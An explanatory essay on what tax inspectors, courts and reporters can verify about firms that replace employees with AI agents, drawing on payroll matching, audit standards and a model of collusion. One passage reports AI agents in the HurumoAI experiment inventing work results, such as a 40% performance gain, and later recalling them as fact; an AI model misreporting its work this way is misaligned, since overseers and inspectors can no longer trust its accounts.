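# What outsiders can verify about an organization that has few human employees

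## How employees make an organization visible to outsiders

Outsiders learn much of what they know about an organization through the people who work there. Tax authorities compare a company's wage returns with its workers' own returns, courts order employees to testify, and reporters call people who have left. Employee-based verification means checking an organization's statements against evidence that exists because it employs people, much of which is a by-product of hiring.

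Outsiders can see less of a company when it hands its work to AI agents. An AI agent is software built on an AI model that pursues goals and takes actions, such as paying bills or signing contracts, without step-by-step human direction. A few-worker organization is a firm or agency in which AI agents do most of the work that employees used to do. Such an organization may be honest, but it is harder for a tax inspector, judge or reporter to find out whether it is.

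### Two firms with the same revenue

Suppose two American companies each take in $100 million a year from the same kind of online business. One has 200 employees, and the other has two employees and 200 AI agents. Outsiders could obtain roughly the following without either company's consent.

| | 200 employees | 2 employees and 200 AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Tax inspector | Wage statements for 200 people, and 200 personal tax returns to compare them with; interviews with current and former staff; bank and payment records | Wage statements and tax returns for two people; interviews with those two; bank and payment records; the AI provider's bills |
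| Court | Sworn testimony from any of the 200 and from people who have left; company documents; records and testimony from banks, suppliers and customers | Sworn testimony from two people; company documents, including logs of the agents' actions; records and testimony from banks, suppliers and customers |
| Reporter | Conversations with any current or former employee willing to talk; court dockets, regulators' letters and advertising archives; customers and suppliers | Conversations with two people, if they are willing; court dockets, regulators' letters and advertising archives; customers and suppliers |

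Banks, customers, suppliers and public archives appear in both columns. Nearly all of the difference is in the entries that depend on staff. The first company has 200 employees, plus everyone who has ever quit, while the second has only two people, likely the owner and somebody the owner trusts. The second company also has many activity logs, but its own systems usually write them.

Medvi, which sells weight-loss drugs online, had $401 million in sales in 2025, according to The Star's *How AI helped 1 man (and his brother)* (2026), a syndicated New York Times report. It now has a staff of two, the founder Matthew Gallagher and his brother, plus some contractors. Its older rival Hims & Hers had 2,442 employees and $2.4 billion in revenue. At that ratio of revenue to staff, Medvi would employ about 400 people.

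Outsiders know the $401 million figure because Medvi agreed to give the Times access to its financials. The paper also interviewed Gallagher's business partners.

Reporters gathered a different sort of information without Medvi's consent. For *The New York Times spotlighted MEDVi*, Buntz (2026) used public sources. He found a February 2026 warning letter in which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected to the way a Medvi-branded website described its drugs, and more than 5,000 active advertisements in Meta's public archive, many under the names of doctors who appeared not to exist. He also went through state licence profiles and federal court dockets. In a statement covered in Futurism's *AI-Powered Drug Marketer Medvi Responds After Allegations About Fake Doctors and Patients*, Gallagher attributed the website to an affiliate marketer and denied that his company had ever received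 an FDA letter. Buntz replied that the letter bore Medvi's name and a Medvi email address.

All of this concerns the company's public side. Outsiders had very little information about its accounts. One commenter on LinkedIn thought the site's traffic was far too low for the revenue, and an accountant recommended an audit. Buntz found nothing that shows the revenue figure is wrong. But a company with 400 staff would have former staff by now, and someone who had worked in its finance department could probably have told outsiders whether the figure was right.

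### What an employee adds

Employees are useful to investigators for reasons that have little to do with their jobs. Each is a separate legal person, with tax records that the employer does not keep and memories that the employer cannot edit. Employees also have their own careers, consciences and sometimes grudges, and they have legal duties that no manager can waive, such as telling the truth under oath. They can also leave the organization and take what they remember with them.

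AI agents, as firms now deploy them, offer little of this. An agent has no tax file and does not resign to join a competitor, and the firm or its supplier can change the agent's stored memory. Its account of events may also be unreliable even when nobody intends to deceive. *A journalist created a startup run almost entirely by AI agents* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) describes HurumoAI, which the journalist Evan Ratliff staffed almost entirely with AI agents as an experiment. The agent acting as chief technology officer once reported a 40% improvement in mobile performance when no development work had taken place. Once an agent had made something up, the claim stayed in its memory and the agent later recalled it as fact. Ratliff put the share of outright fabrication at about 10%. An inspector who interviewed HurumoAI's staff would have heard detailed accounts of work that never happened. This was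 one journalist's experiment, though, and a more careful firm with newer models might well do better.

Workers can make an organization visible to outsiders even if they are not legally its employees. Davis (2026) points out in *Beware of the billion-dollar business with zero employees* that DoorDash, the delivery company, has 23,700 employees and eight million drivers who are not employees. Each driver has a tax file and can remember the work, so DoorDash is nothing like an organization with few workers. Medvi is an in-between case. Two other companies, CareValidate and OpenLoop Health, supply it with doctors, pharmacies, shipping and compliance, so many people know about the drugs, though very few of them can know much about Medvi's finances.

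Employees give outsiders three kinds of evidence: routine records, voluntary disclosure and compelled testimony. Routine records are those that hiring generates, such as wage statements, tax deductions and insurance contributions. They arrive on a schedule, whether or not anyone suspects the firm of wrongdoing. They make up much of a firm's administrative visibility, which is how much the state can learn about the firm from records it routinely receives.

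Voluntary disclosure happens when an employee tells a regulator or a reporter something without being ordered to. Van Loo (2026), in the law review article *A Public Calling for Private Employees*, quotes an earlier study that called private employees "the single most significant source for detecting and preventing crime". His examples include the unsound blood tests at Theranos and the millions of fake accounts at Wells Fargo. These famous scandals are not a representative sample, and the quotation supports Van Loo's own argument that regulators should rely more on ordinary staff. He also acknowledges that voluntary disclosure works badly, because employers use nondisclosure agreements to frighten staff away from regulators. In one study of fraud suits that he cites, employers retaliated in the vast majority of cases.

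Compelled testimony is testimony that a person is legally required to give, usually under oath, with penalties for lying or refusing. It normally comes after someone already suspects something, but it can reveal things nobody wrote down, such as who knew about a problem and when.

Each of these kinds of evidence helps outsiders find the others. A payroll list identifies potential witnesses, and a lawyer can use one employee's tip to decide what to ask the next. When a firm drops from 200 employees to two, outsiders therefore lose both wage records and the leads they would have used to find other evidence.

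### How far firms run with few workers

As of late 2026, companies with no people are still experiments, but enough companies have noticeably fewer people for economists to measure them. In *AI-Native Firms*, Kim and Koning (2026) compared startups built around AI with other startups of the same industry and age. The AI-native firms were 25% smaller at comparable valuations, and their shares of managers and of entry-level workers were each about 15% lower. According to HRD's *Will AI-native firms require fewer workers?*, the sample included nearly 2,900 startups from the Y Combinator programme and tens of thousands of other venture-backed companies. Researchers at UNC Kenan-Flagler, a business school, studied nearly 95,000 American startups and found that generative AI weakens the link between growing and hiring.

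A 25% staff cut does little harm to verification, because a firm with 150 employees instead of 200 still has plenty of people for an inspector to ask. The concern is firms with very few employees. Mint's *These AI-native companies have tiny staffs and fewer bosses* profiles Pointhound, a travel-booking company with four full-time staff, a fleet of AI agents and 750,000 users in a year. Its founder's previous business employed about 150 people. Nolan (2026) describes Maor Shlomo, who had built a company of more than 100 people and then set out to build one without them. He created Base44, a tool for making software by chatting with an AI, in four months, and sold it to Wix for $80 million.

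Walker (2026) observes in *Startups Grow Faster With Fewer Employees Than Ever* that AI-native startups spend as much as ever, but that the spending is shifting from payroll to tokens, the units by which AI providers bill. This leaves a tax inspector with fewer tax files to check, because money that would have been paid to many employees, each with their own file, goes to one supplier instead.

Businesses without employees are not new. The Census Bureau (2026) counted 30.4 million US establishments with no paid staff in 2023, against 5.58 million firms with between one and 499 employees. Morris County EDC's *Census Bureau Data Tell the Small Business Story* puts the receipts of the businesses without staff at nearly $1.8 trillion, or about $59,000 each. All American businesses together had receipts of about $50 trillion (Census Bureau, 2025). A state can tolerate seeing little of a business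 that takes in $59,000, but it has more reason to look closely at one that takes in $400 million without staff.

High-earning one-person businesses seem to be becoming more common. The Peak reports, using data from the payments company Stripe, that the number earning over $1 million a year more than doubled between 2023 and 2025. *Solo founding is at an all-time high* (Carey, 2026) found that solo founders set up 63% of the corporations formed through Stripe's incorporation service in the second quarter of 2026, although a founder without a cofounder may still hire people. Solo founders' median revenue in the first six months fell 23% in 2025, while revenue at the top decile rose 19%.

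Official statistics can miss a boom in businesses without staff. In Britain, sign-ups to Stripe doubled in two years while new entries at Companies House, the register of companies, barely moved, according to Enterprise Nation. The American and French statistical offices recorded the same boom in their own countries. Whether a business without staff is visible therefore depends on which records the state keeps.

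Few firms let an agent manage, and those that do usually still have people working for them. HurumoAI, which had no income, had a human intern. Mint's *AI isn't just another tech revolution* describes a café where an AI agent handles hiring, scheduling and stock, while human baristas make the coffee and could testify about the arrangement. Some people would like to go further. *‘The ideal number of human employees inside of any company is zero’* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports the technologist Daniel Miessler's view that owners never wanted a payroll, and *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026) proposes a company form built for AI agents.

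### What makes evidence independent

Independent evidence is evidence that the organization it describes cannot create, alter or withhold on its own. Hardly anything meets that definition perfectly, so it helps to ask how close a given record comes. Five questions do most of the work:

1. Who has custody of it, meaning who holds it and is able to change or delete it?
2. Do the people who make or hold it have interests that differ from the firm's?
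3. How many parties would have to collude, that is, agree to report something other than the truth, in order to falsify it?
4. What would falsifying it cost, in money, effort and legal risk?
5. Can an outsider compel someone to produce it?

Take a wage statement from the 200-person firm. The worker and the state both hold copies. The worker wants credit for the tax that the employer has deducted. A false figure needs the worker's silence as well as the employer's lie, and the two must keep it up year after year, at the risk of prosecution. The state receives the statement by law. (An employer and a worker who both prefer cash can still beat the system, so this is good evidence and not perfect evidence.)

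The two-person firm holds the only copy of its sales ledger. One person can change it in a few minutes, and nobody with a different interest has ever handled it. A court can order the firm to hand over the ledger, which is useful, but the order doesn't make the ledger more reliable, because the court gets it in whatever state the firm left it.

Auditors reached a similar view long before AI agents existed. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the rules for audits of listed companies in the United States. Its standard on evidence, *AS 1105*, treats evidence from a knowledgeable source independent of the company as more reliable than evidence from internal sources alone, and evidence the auditor obtains directly as more reliable than evidence obtained indirectly. Under the standard, asking company personnel questions, known as inquiry, is never enough by itself to support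 a conclusion about whether a control works. This limit applies even though human staff can be prosecuted, so it is hard to see why auditors should rely more on the answers of a firm's AI agents.

Another rule in the standard that matters for firms with few workers covers outside documents that the company passes to the auditor, such as a bank statement forwarded as a file. The auditor must find out how the company received and kept the file, and then test either whether the company altered it or whether the company's controls over such files work. The rule is new and applies to fiscal years beginning on or after 15 December 2025 (PCAOB, 2025). Confirmation, in which the bank answers the auditor directly, is more reliable.

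The other rule is that more evidence of the same type cannot make up for poor quality. Two hundred agents may produce millions of log entries, but if one system writes them all and one firm holds them, an outsider still has only one type of evidence.

AS 1105 treats a company's internal records as more reliable when the company's controls over them are effective, and an auditor can test those controls. Many controls, though, consist of one employee approving what another has prepared, which is a weak check when the only two employees are brothers. The standard also applies only to audits under PCAOB rules, and a private company with no outside investors may never have one.

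People often offer transparency, a firm's own publication of facts about itself, in place of independent evidence. Medvi's website, for example, carried a notice that people in its advertisements "may be actors or AI portraying doctors". This was a disclosure of sorts, but Medvi chose the words and could take them down.

Internal oversight, the checking that a firm does on itself, employs many people. Van Loo cites official estimates of 383,620 compliance officers in the United States in 2023, against 646,310 police patrol officers. Compliance officers work for the firm, but they may also one day talk to a regulator. If a firm replaces its compliance officer with an AI agent, its oversight may well improve, but regulators lose a potential witness.

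An outside auditor needs an anchor, which is a piece of independent evidence against which to check the organization's other statements. For example, an auditor can use a balance confirmed directly by the bank to check the cash account and, through it, much of the sales ledger. Without an anchor, the auditor can establish only that the organization's records agree with each other, which would also be true of competently forged records.

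### The argument in four premises

The case for worrying about few-worker organizations runs as follows:

1. Outsiders need evidence that the organization does not control.
2. Much of that evidence comes from the organization's staff.
3. AI agents do not supply it.
4. Nothing else fills the gap.

If all four hold, outsiders lose much of their ability to check a firm as it replaces its staff with agents, even if its conduct stays the same.

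The first premise is the safest, since the audit rules are already based on it. The second holds to different degrees for different questions. Staff are unusually good at revealing wages and hidden wrongdoing. They are not unusually good at revealing misleading advertisements, which the FDA and a few reporters identified in Medvi's case without any insider. The third premise looks right for agents whose memory and logs the firm holds, but firms choose to set them up that way, and somebody else could hold the logs.

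Most of the disagreement should be about the fourth premise. A firm with no staff still has a bank, customers, suppliers and an AI provider, all of which keep records that the firm cannot rewrite. Stripe's data showed a boom in British one-person businesses that did not appear in the company register. But each counterparty sees only its own dealings with the firm. A bank can confirm when a payment arrived, but its records will rarely show what the payment was really for or what the owner knew when he took it.

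## Payroll records and tax withholding

Payroll records are the most regular and best-measured evidence that staff provide. An American employer must report each worker's pay to several public bodies, and the worker later reports what she received to some of the same bodies.

### One wage payment

Withholding means that an employer deducts tax from wages and pays it directly to the state. If a worker at the 200-person company earns $5,000 a month, the company withholds $310 for Social Security (the public pension scheme), $72.50 for Medicare (the health programme for older people), and some income tax on payday. It adds $382.50 of its own for the two programmes and sends the money to the Treasury, usually within days.

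Each quarter, the company files a return with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) giving its workforce's total wages and tax. It also sends its state's unemployment agency a list of each worker's name and earnings. After the year ends, it fills in a wage statement, Form W-2, for each worker. It sends one copy to the Social Security Administration, which shares it with the IRS, and another to the worker.

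In the spring a worker files her own tax return, reporting her wages and claiming credit for the tax withheld. IRS computers compare her return with her employer's wage statement. If she has left out $10,000, she can expect a letter proposing more tax. The IRS and the Social Security Administration also compare the total of a company's wage statements with its quarterly returns, which can expose an employer that deducted tax and kept it.

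Some false or missing reports come to light only when a worker loses her job and claims unemployment benefit. The state agency then looks for her in the company's quarterly lists. If she isn't there, the agency will want to see her payslips and will question the company. *Why Can Modern Governments Tax So Much* (Kleven, Kreiner and Saez, 2015) describes a Japanese rule that lets laid-off workers claim benefit even if their employer never paid its contributions. Their claims lead the government to employers that have not paid. Workers who have already been laid off also risk less by exposing the firm.

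An American's public pension depends on her recorded lifetime earnings. She can look up the record and ask the government to correct it, normally within a little over three years, but many people never check.

The state gets two accounts of each wage payment, one from the employer and one from the worker. The employer's account is an example of third-party reporting, in which one party to a payment reports the other's income or dealings to the tax authority. The workers' accounts together are in effect a second account of the firm's wage bill. If a firm has 200 workers and each confirms their own wages, they have confirmed the total.

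The worker would pay less tax if she and her employer both underreported her wages. But she also has reasons to want them reported in full, since she wants a full pension, her tax credit, and a wage statement that will satisfy a mortgage lender. A mismatch between the two reports can trigger an audit, and agreements to cheat get harder to keep as more people join them.

The check also depends on the worker knowing what her employer reported. In Denmark the tax authority fills in people's returns from the employers' figures. Kleven and colleagues suggest in a footnote that such automatic systems may weaken the check, because workers may no longer have to certify the figure or even be aware of it. The state would then be relying on the employer's report alone, even though the worker's return appeared to confirm it.

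### How well the matching works

Taxpayers misreport a much larger share of their income when nobody else reports it to the IRS. The newest IRS figures show that they misreport 1% of income subject to both substantial reporting and withholding, 6% of income subject to reporting but not withholding, and 55% of income subject to little or no reporting, such as that of most sole proprietors (people who run an unincorporated business on their own). An older IRS study found a similar pattern, with 56% misreported under little or no reporting and less than 5% under substantial reporting.

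These rates come from audits of a random sample of returns, so they do not depend on whom the IRS already suspected. *Tax Gap* (2024), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reports that individuals who understated their income cost the government about $278 billion a year in 2014–2016. Wages, which are most of what Americans earn, accounted for only $7 billion of that, while sole proprietors' income accounted for $80 billion.

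The $80 billion is partly guesswork. Examiners found only $34 billion, and the IRS raised that figure to estimate what a hypothetical best examiner would have found. IRS officials told GAO that they did not know whether the adjustment was too big or too small. The contrast with wages does not depend on it, since even $34 billion is nearly five times the adjusted figure for wages.

The age of the data is a bigger concern. Johnson, in *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts*, notes that current projections are still based on audits of 2014–2016 returns. The IRS was due to publish an update in the fall of 2025, but EconoTimes' *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Update Leaves $606 Billion Estimate as Latest* shows that it had not done so by mid-November 2026. So no official figures show how compliance has changed since firms began handing work to AI agents. The random sample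 of returns has also shrunk, from about 45,000 for 2001 to an expected 4,000 a year.

A sceptic could also say that the IRS rates compare different sorts of people, since those who dislike paying tax may go into business for themselves. Sole proprietors also have expenses they can exaggerate, and wage earners mostly do not.

An experiment in Denmark helps with this objection. For *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat* (2011), Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues worked with the Danish tax authority on a representative sample of over 40,000 individual filers. The authority thoroughly audited a random half and did not audit the rest. The next year, it sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen filers.

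Evasion was close to zero on income reported by third parties but substantial on income that people reported themselves. The audits and letters made people declare more of their self-reported income. They had no effect on third-party-reported income, presumably because people were already declaring nearly all of it. A lack of opportunity to evade fits these results better than honesty does, because if Danes paid tax on their wages mainly out of honesty, they should have evaded much less on their self-reported income.

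In another part of the same experiment, the authority audited 1,650 firms at random, and Kleven and colleagues sorted the results by number of employees in their 2015 paper. At firms with no employees, auditors detected evasion equal to 4.7% of revenue, and the rate fell steeply as the number of employees rose. True evasion at the firms without employees was probably much higher, because auditors miss the most evasion at small informal businesses.

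This result supports only limited conclusions, because Danish firms with no employees in 2006 were mostly tiny, and tiny firms differ from large ones in more than staff numbers. They take more cash and borrow less from banks. They also tend to keep more of their revenue as profit, so hiding the same share of profit amounts to a larger share of revenue. The Danish data can't show whether a firm with two employees and $400 million in sales would behave like the one-man businesses or like the large companies. Kleven and colleagues say that further work would have to separate the effect of size from the effects of bank links and dealings between firms.

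There is better evidence from Mexico that workers affect how accurately firms report wages. *Enlisting Employees in Improving Payroll-Tax Compliance* (Kumler, Verhoogen and Frías, 2013) compared the wages that firms reported to the social security agency with the wages that workers reported in a household survey. Workers had little reason to understate their pay in the survey, so a gap between the two suggests that the firm under-reported. The gaps were extensive, but smaller at larger firms.

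A pension reform in 1997 then tied pensions more closely to reported wages for younger workers than for older ones, many of whom could still expect a pension under the old rules. This gave younger workers a new reason to care about under-reporting, since a false report would now cost them more. Under-reporting fell for younger workers relative to older ones, even though the tax authority and often the employer were the same.

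This shows that a second copy of a record does little unless its holder benefits from the record being accurate. A firm could easily give each of its AI agents a record of every payment it makes, but the agents have no pensions that depend on those records being right.

### Headcount as evidence about the rest of the firm

Payroll figures are also useful for checking claims unrelated to wage tax. In 2009 the accounting researchers Brazel, Jones and Zimbelman tested whether headcount could help auditors find fraud. They paired firms that had committed accounting fraud with competitors that had not, and compared each firm's revenue growth with its growth in things that are harder to fake, such as staff and facilities. The gap between the two growth rates was significantly larger at the fraudulent firms, and it remained a useful indicator when the researchers added known warning signs to the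 analysis.

One of their cases was Del Global Technologies, a maker of medical imaging equipment that reported strong revenue growth in a year when its number of employees was falling. A manager can invent sales by changing only the ledger, but to make the headcount match, he must also invent employees and explain why the company hasn't withheld any tax for them.

The headcount in an annual report is the firm's own figure, so its reliability depends on whether someone can check it against payroll filings. An auditor can ask to see those filings, but a reporter can't because tax returns are confidential.

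AI is making this signal less reliable. Revenue growing much faster than staff used to be unusual, but companies increasingly plan for it. UNC Kenan-Flagler found that generative AI weakens the link between growth and hiring, which makes that link less useful for detecting fraud. Medvi, with $401 million in sales and a staff of two, would fail any such test by a wide margin even if its accounts were accurate. An auditor could compare revenue with computing bills instead, but nobody yet has decades of known frauds to test that ratio against.

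The pandemic tested payroll records on a much larger scale. Under the Paycheck Protection Program, the US government backed about $800 billion in loans to businesses and later forgave most of them. A business could usually borrow up to two and a half times its average monthly payroll, so it could get a larger loan by claiming more staff. Many applicants overstated their staff, and some forged the payroll tax forms they could send lenders as proof.

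Investigators caught many fraudulent borrowers in the Paycheck Protection Program by comparing the payroll they claimed with records held elsewhere. In one early case, prosecutors charged a Florida man who had obtained $3.9 million in loans. He had claimed millions of dollars in payroll for the first quarter of 2020, but state and bank records showed little or none. In 2023, the inspector general of the Small Business Administration, which ran the programme, estimated that $64 billion of the programme's loans were potentially fraudulent, though the agency itself thought there had been much less fraud.

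The same tax form was thus good evidence only when it came from the government's files rather than from the borrower. Lenders mostly saw the borrower's version, because the programme was meant to lend quickly. Self-employed people with no staff could also borrow, based on their own tax returns, and investigators had no wage reports to compare with their claims.

Some laws go further and treat headcount as evidence that a firm is real. The US Corporate Transparency Act, which Congress passed to expose the owners of shell companies, exempts companies from reporting their owners if they have more than 20 full-time employees in the United States, over $5 million in US sales and a physical US office. The reasoning is that such companies are already visible. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted all companies formed in the United States, so the test now matters much less than Congress intended.

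Economic substance laws use staff in a similar way. Bermuda, the Cayman Islands, Jersey and several other low-tax jurisdictions adopted them around 2019, under pressure from the European Union. A company that books certain kinds of profit there must show that it does the work there, with evidence that includes enough qualified employees, as well as premises and spending. The global minimum tax, which applies to multinational groups with revenue of at least €750 million, has a milder rule that lets a group shield some profit in proportion to its payroll and physical assets in a country.

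A firm run by AI agents does badly under all of these rules, but the results differ. The original Corporate Transparency Act would have required it to name its owners, which seems right for a firm the state otherwise knows little about. Under an economic substance law, a firm that really does its work in Jersey with software might look like a shell. Lawmakers could fix this by accepting computing equipment or spending as evidence of substance. But a firm can rent computing from anywhere, and it's harder to say where an agent works than where a person does.

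### Where payroll evidence fails

A payroll can include ghost employees, who do no work for the firm and may not exist. A manager may create them to steal their wages, or a firm may create them to look bigger than it is. The IRS has warned of a cruder scheme in which people make up an employer, some wages and a large amount of withheld tax, and then claim a refund. The same person writes both the employer's and the employee's accounts, so the two can be expected to agree.

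Ghost employees cost money, since the firm must pay tax on their wages, and each one needs an identity that will pass a check. If the firm uses a real person's Social Security number, that person may notice strange earnings on her record. The paperwork also used to deter this kind of fraud, but AI agents are good at paperwork. Faking a headcount may therefore become easier at the same time as firms with fewer human employees find a headcount test harder to pass honestly.

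Cash wages present the opposite problem of real workers with no records. The employer saves payroll tax and the worker saves income tax, so both may be content with this arrangement until the worker needs benefits. Random audits can also miss these wages, so the 1% figure is most reliable for employers already in the system.

Contractors are harder for outsiders to check than employees but easier than AI. An American firm must report what it pays an individual contractor if the year's total reaches a threshold, which Congress raised from $600 to $2,000 for payments made from 2026. The firm usually withholds no tax. Contractors, like DoorDash's drivers, have tax files and can remember their work, but much of their income is subject to little or no third-party reporting, and people misreport 55% of such income. A firm that replaces employees with contractors therefore becomes harder to check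 even if it uses no AI.

Replacing the contractors with agents removes even the report of what they were paid. American firms generally don't have to report payments to corporations for services, and AI providers are corporations. The company with 200 employees might pay them $15 million a year and send out 200 wage statements, but if it paid the same amount to an AI provider, it would normally send out none. The provider would record the sale in its books, but the IRS would not automatically receive a report naming the customer.

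The IRS matches records by computer, but its staff have to follow up on the mismatches. CBS News' *IRS audit revenue plunged following mass layoffs, Treasury watchdog finds* reports that the agency had 17,517 audit and collection staff in January 2026, almost 10,000 fewer than in fiscal 2024. Revenue from audits fell 35% in fiscal 2025, to $6.5 billion. The staff losses affect withholding less than other kinds of enforcement, because employers send in the money before the IRS has to pursue it.

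The biggest limit of payroll records is that they reveal very little about what a firm does. They show how many people worked there, when, and for how much. Theranos and Wells Fargo both had large payrolls, but an inspector who matched every wage statement would still have had to talk to employees to learn about the unreliable blood tests or the fake accounts.

### What a firm with no payroll still files

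A firm without employees still appears in government records. An American corporation must file an income tax return every year, even if it made no money. Depending on its business and its state, it also files some of the following.

| Filing | What the firm states | Who could contradict it |
|---|---|---|
| Corporate income tax return | Revenue, costs and profit | No single person or company outside the firm |
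| State sales tax return | Taxable sales | Customers, each for their own purchases |
| Reports of payments to contractors | What it paid each person | Each contractor |
| State annual report | Address, directors or managers | The people it names |

None of these filings gives the state a regular second source of information about the whole business. Banks and card processors send the IRS some reports about firms, but these help verify receipts more than costs. An inspector who doubts a $15 million deduction for AI services will have to ask the provider.

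Many one-person corporations also have payroll obligations. An owner who does substantial work for his own corporation generally counts as its employee, so the corporation should pay him wages, withhold tax and give him a wage statement. The IRS then receives two reports of his pay, as it does for the worker on $5,000 a month, but the owner has prepared both.

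## Why a large workforce makes collusion hard

Wage earners in rich countries evade very little tax, even though comparing employers' wage reports with employees' wouldn't catch an employer and staff who agreed on the same false figures and shared the tax they saved.

Kleven and colleagues used an economic model, published in *Economica* in 2016, to argue that collusion is hard to sustain in a large firm. In their model, a firm and its staff can easily agree to collude, but the agreement is unlikely to last when any one of many people could reveal it.

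### The model

Imagine a firm with N employees that reports lower wages to the tax authority than it actually pays. It keeps accurate books, because a large business can hardly run without them, and everyone who works there knows both the true wages and the reported ones. The tax authority can detect the cheating only if an insider reveals the true books. The firm and its staff must then pay the tax they evaded plus a fine of t times that tax.

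If all the employees could bind themselves never to talk, they would pay no tax at all, because they could report no wages and share the saving at no extra risk.

Real employees can't bind themselves like this. One may fall out with the boss, a new recruit may have moral objections, and somebody may show an inspector the wrong file by mistake. Let e be the chance that any one employee reveals the true books for some such reason, and assume that each employee's chance is independent of everyone else's. One employee then stays silent with probability 1 − e, and all N stay silent with probability (1 − e)^N. The chance of exposure is therefore

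1 − (1 − e)^N

Evading a dollar of tax saves a dollar now but costs 1 + t dollars if anybody talks. Evasion stops paying when the expected cost is at least a dollar:

(1 + t) × [1 − (1 − e)^N] ≥ 1

This rearranges to the condition for honest reporting:

(1 − e)^N ≤ t/(1 + t)

The left side is the chance that everyone keeps quiet, which shrinks as the firm grows. If the fine and each employee's chance of talking are both above zero, firms above a certain size report honestly. Smaller firms hide everything, because each additional dollar they hide has the same expected gain as the last.

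Kleven and colleagues do not estimate e. For illustration, suppose e is 1% and the fine is half the evaded tax, so t = 0.5. The right side of the condition is then one third, and evasion stops paying once the firm has about 110 employees (log(1/3)/log(0.99)).

| People who know | Chance of exposure | Expected cost of evading $1 million in tax | Fine needed to deter evasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0% | $30,000 | 49 times the tax |
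| 5 | 4.9% | $74,000 | 19 times the tax |
| 50 | 39.5% | $592,000 | 1.5 times the tax |
| 110 | 66.9% | $1,003,000 | 0.5 times the tax |
| 200 | 86.6% | $1,299,000 | 0.15 times the tax |

By evading $1 million, the company with 200 employees would lose about $300,000 on average, while the company with two would gain $970,000. Deterring a firm of five with the same fine would require each employee to have about a 20% chance of talking. Governments can't simply impose enormous fines, because punishments have to be proportionate and fraud is often hard to tell from an honest mistake.

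The model also explains why there is far less tax evasion than the standard theory, which dates from 1972, predicts. In that theory, a taxpayer decides alone whether to evade, weighing the fine against the chance of an audit, and would often evade because audits are rare and fines are modest. In the model by Kleven and colleagues, large firms pay in full even though an audit finds nothing without an insider's help. The Danish audits found less evasion at firms with more employees, which fits this account but also fits several others.

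### When only a few people know

In another version of the model, each employee knows only about his own wages, so only those whose wages the firm misreports can expose it. The firm can then limit how many people might talk. It does best by misreporting the pay of its highest earners, who save it the most per person, and reporting everyone else's honestly. With the same numbers as before, it would always misreport the pay of fewer than 110 people. If they all earned the same, the best number would be about 47, because each person added also puts the savings from the others at risk.

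If 47 people in a firm of 10,000 collude to hide their wages, the state still collects most of the tax, because those wages are usually a small part of the total. Kleven and colleagues think collusion within a small group may describe how large companies cheat. Such companies mostly cheat by hiding profits in illegal tax shelters, not by conspiring with ordinary workers over wages. Only a few key accountants understand the shelters, and the companies have good reason to keep everyone else ignorant.

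This result is reassuring only if the insiders account for a small part of the firm's income. In the company with two employees and 200 AI agents, the insiders are the entire staff, and they could hide the entire profit on $100 million of sales without having to conceal it from any other employee.

Kleven and colleagues also work out what happens when the state offers informants a share of the money it recovers. An informant must repay his own evaded tax, plus the fine, but his reward grows with the amount recovered from everyone. He therefore stays quiet only if his own part of the evasion is at least as large as the reward share. If the reward is 15%, seven people can't each have 15% of the evasion, so at least one of them gains by talking. The American tax authority pays between 15% and 30% in large cases. By this reasoning, that should deter evasion at any firm with seven or more employees,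 or four or more at the top rate.

If two people split the evaded tax equally, the reward for informing would have to exceed half of it. In theory, a smaller reward could also work if the state forgave one informant everything and added a small payment from what it recovered from the other. Kleven and colleagues don't trust this scheme, because an informant may lose a job and a friendship, and a small payment won't make up for that. The payment might have to be larger still if the other person is a brother, as at Medvi. They show that no scheme works for one person, since nobody else knows about the evasion.

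Firms used to lose output if they stayed small to keep a secret. In the economy-wide part of Kleven and colleagues' model, a firm can always avoid exposure by employing few people, but it then produces less per worker than a firm of the best size. If tax takes 30% of income, staying small to cheat is worthwhile only if the small firm produces more than 70% as much per worker as the large one. Kleven and colleagues use this trade-off to explain why governments in rich countries grew so much in the twentieth century. In their account, technology favoured large firms, which are easy to tax.

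AI agents may reverse this. If two people with agents can produce as much as 200 people without them, a dishonest owner can keep secrets without giving up any output. This is an inference from the model, which was not about AI. But it suggests that some owners may choose to have few employees partly for secrecy, so the worry is not limited to firms that happen to have few.

### How well the assumptions hold for people

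The figure of 110 employees depends heavily on the assumed 1% chance that an employee talks. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, used the same term, one minus the chance that everyone keeps quiet, to study how long large conspiracies could stay secret. From three real scandals, he estimated the chance of a leak at between 4 and 245 in a million per person per year. Evasion over one year would stop being worthwhile at about 4,500 employees using the highest estimate, and at about 270,000 using the lowest.

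Those rates are deliberately low. Grimes counted everyone who might have known, including all 30,000 staff of the US National Security Agency for a surveillance programme that most of them had probably never heard of. For a scandal over the FBI's forensic laboratory he counted 500 people, though only 28 examiners did the hair analysis at issue. With 28 instead of 500, his formula gives about 0.4% a year, which is closer to the 1% in the example. But the rates could also be too high, because all three secrets came out and nobody can collect data on the ones that didn't. The safest conclusion is that a secret is more likely to come out when more people know it, but nobody knows how many people it takes to make exposure likely.

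The state also has more chances to learn a secret the longer people must keep it. Five people keeping a secret for ten years give the state as many chances as fifty people keeping it for one, as long as each year brings a new chance that somebody talks.

People's decisions are not fully independent either. In an experiment by Choo, Grimm and colleagues (2019), *Whistleblowing and diffusion of responsibility*, players shared out a pot of money, and the few who knew its size could tell the others. These insiders did not leave it to each other to speak up when they stood to gain from it, but many did when altruism was the only motive. This matters because real informants seem to act mostly on principle. Beri (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies*, found apparently moral motives in at least 87% of cases.

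If each person becomes less likely to talk as the number of possible informants grows, adding employees raises the chance of exposure by less than the formula implies. Suppose each employee of a ten-person firm has a 1% chance of talking, and that chance halves whenever the staff doubles. The chance of exposure then stays at about 10% however large the firm becomes.

Employees may also all miss the same thing. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which programs that different people had written separately failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. The paper attributes this to people with similar training making similar mistakes. Forty accountants from the same background might likewise all accept a bad argument that a tax shelter is legal.

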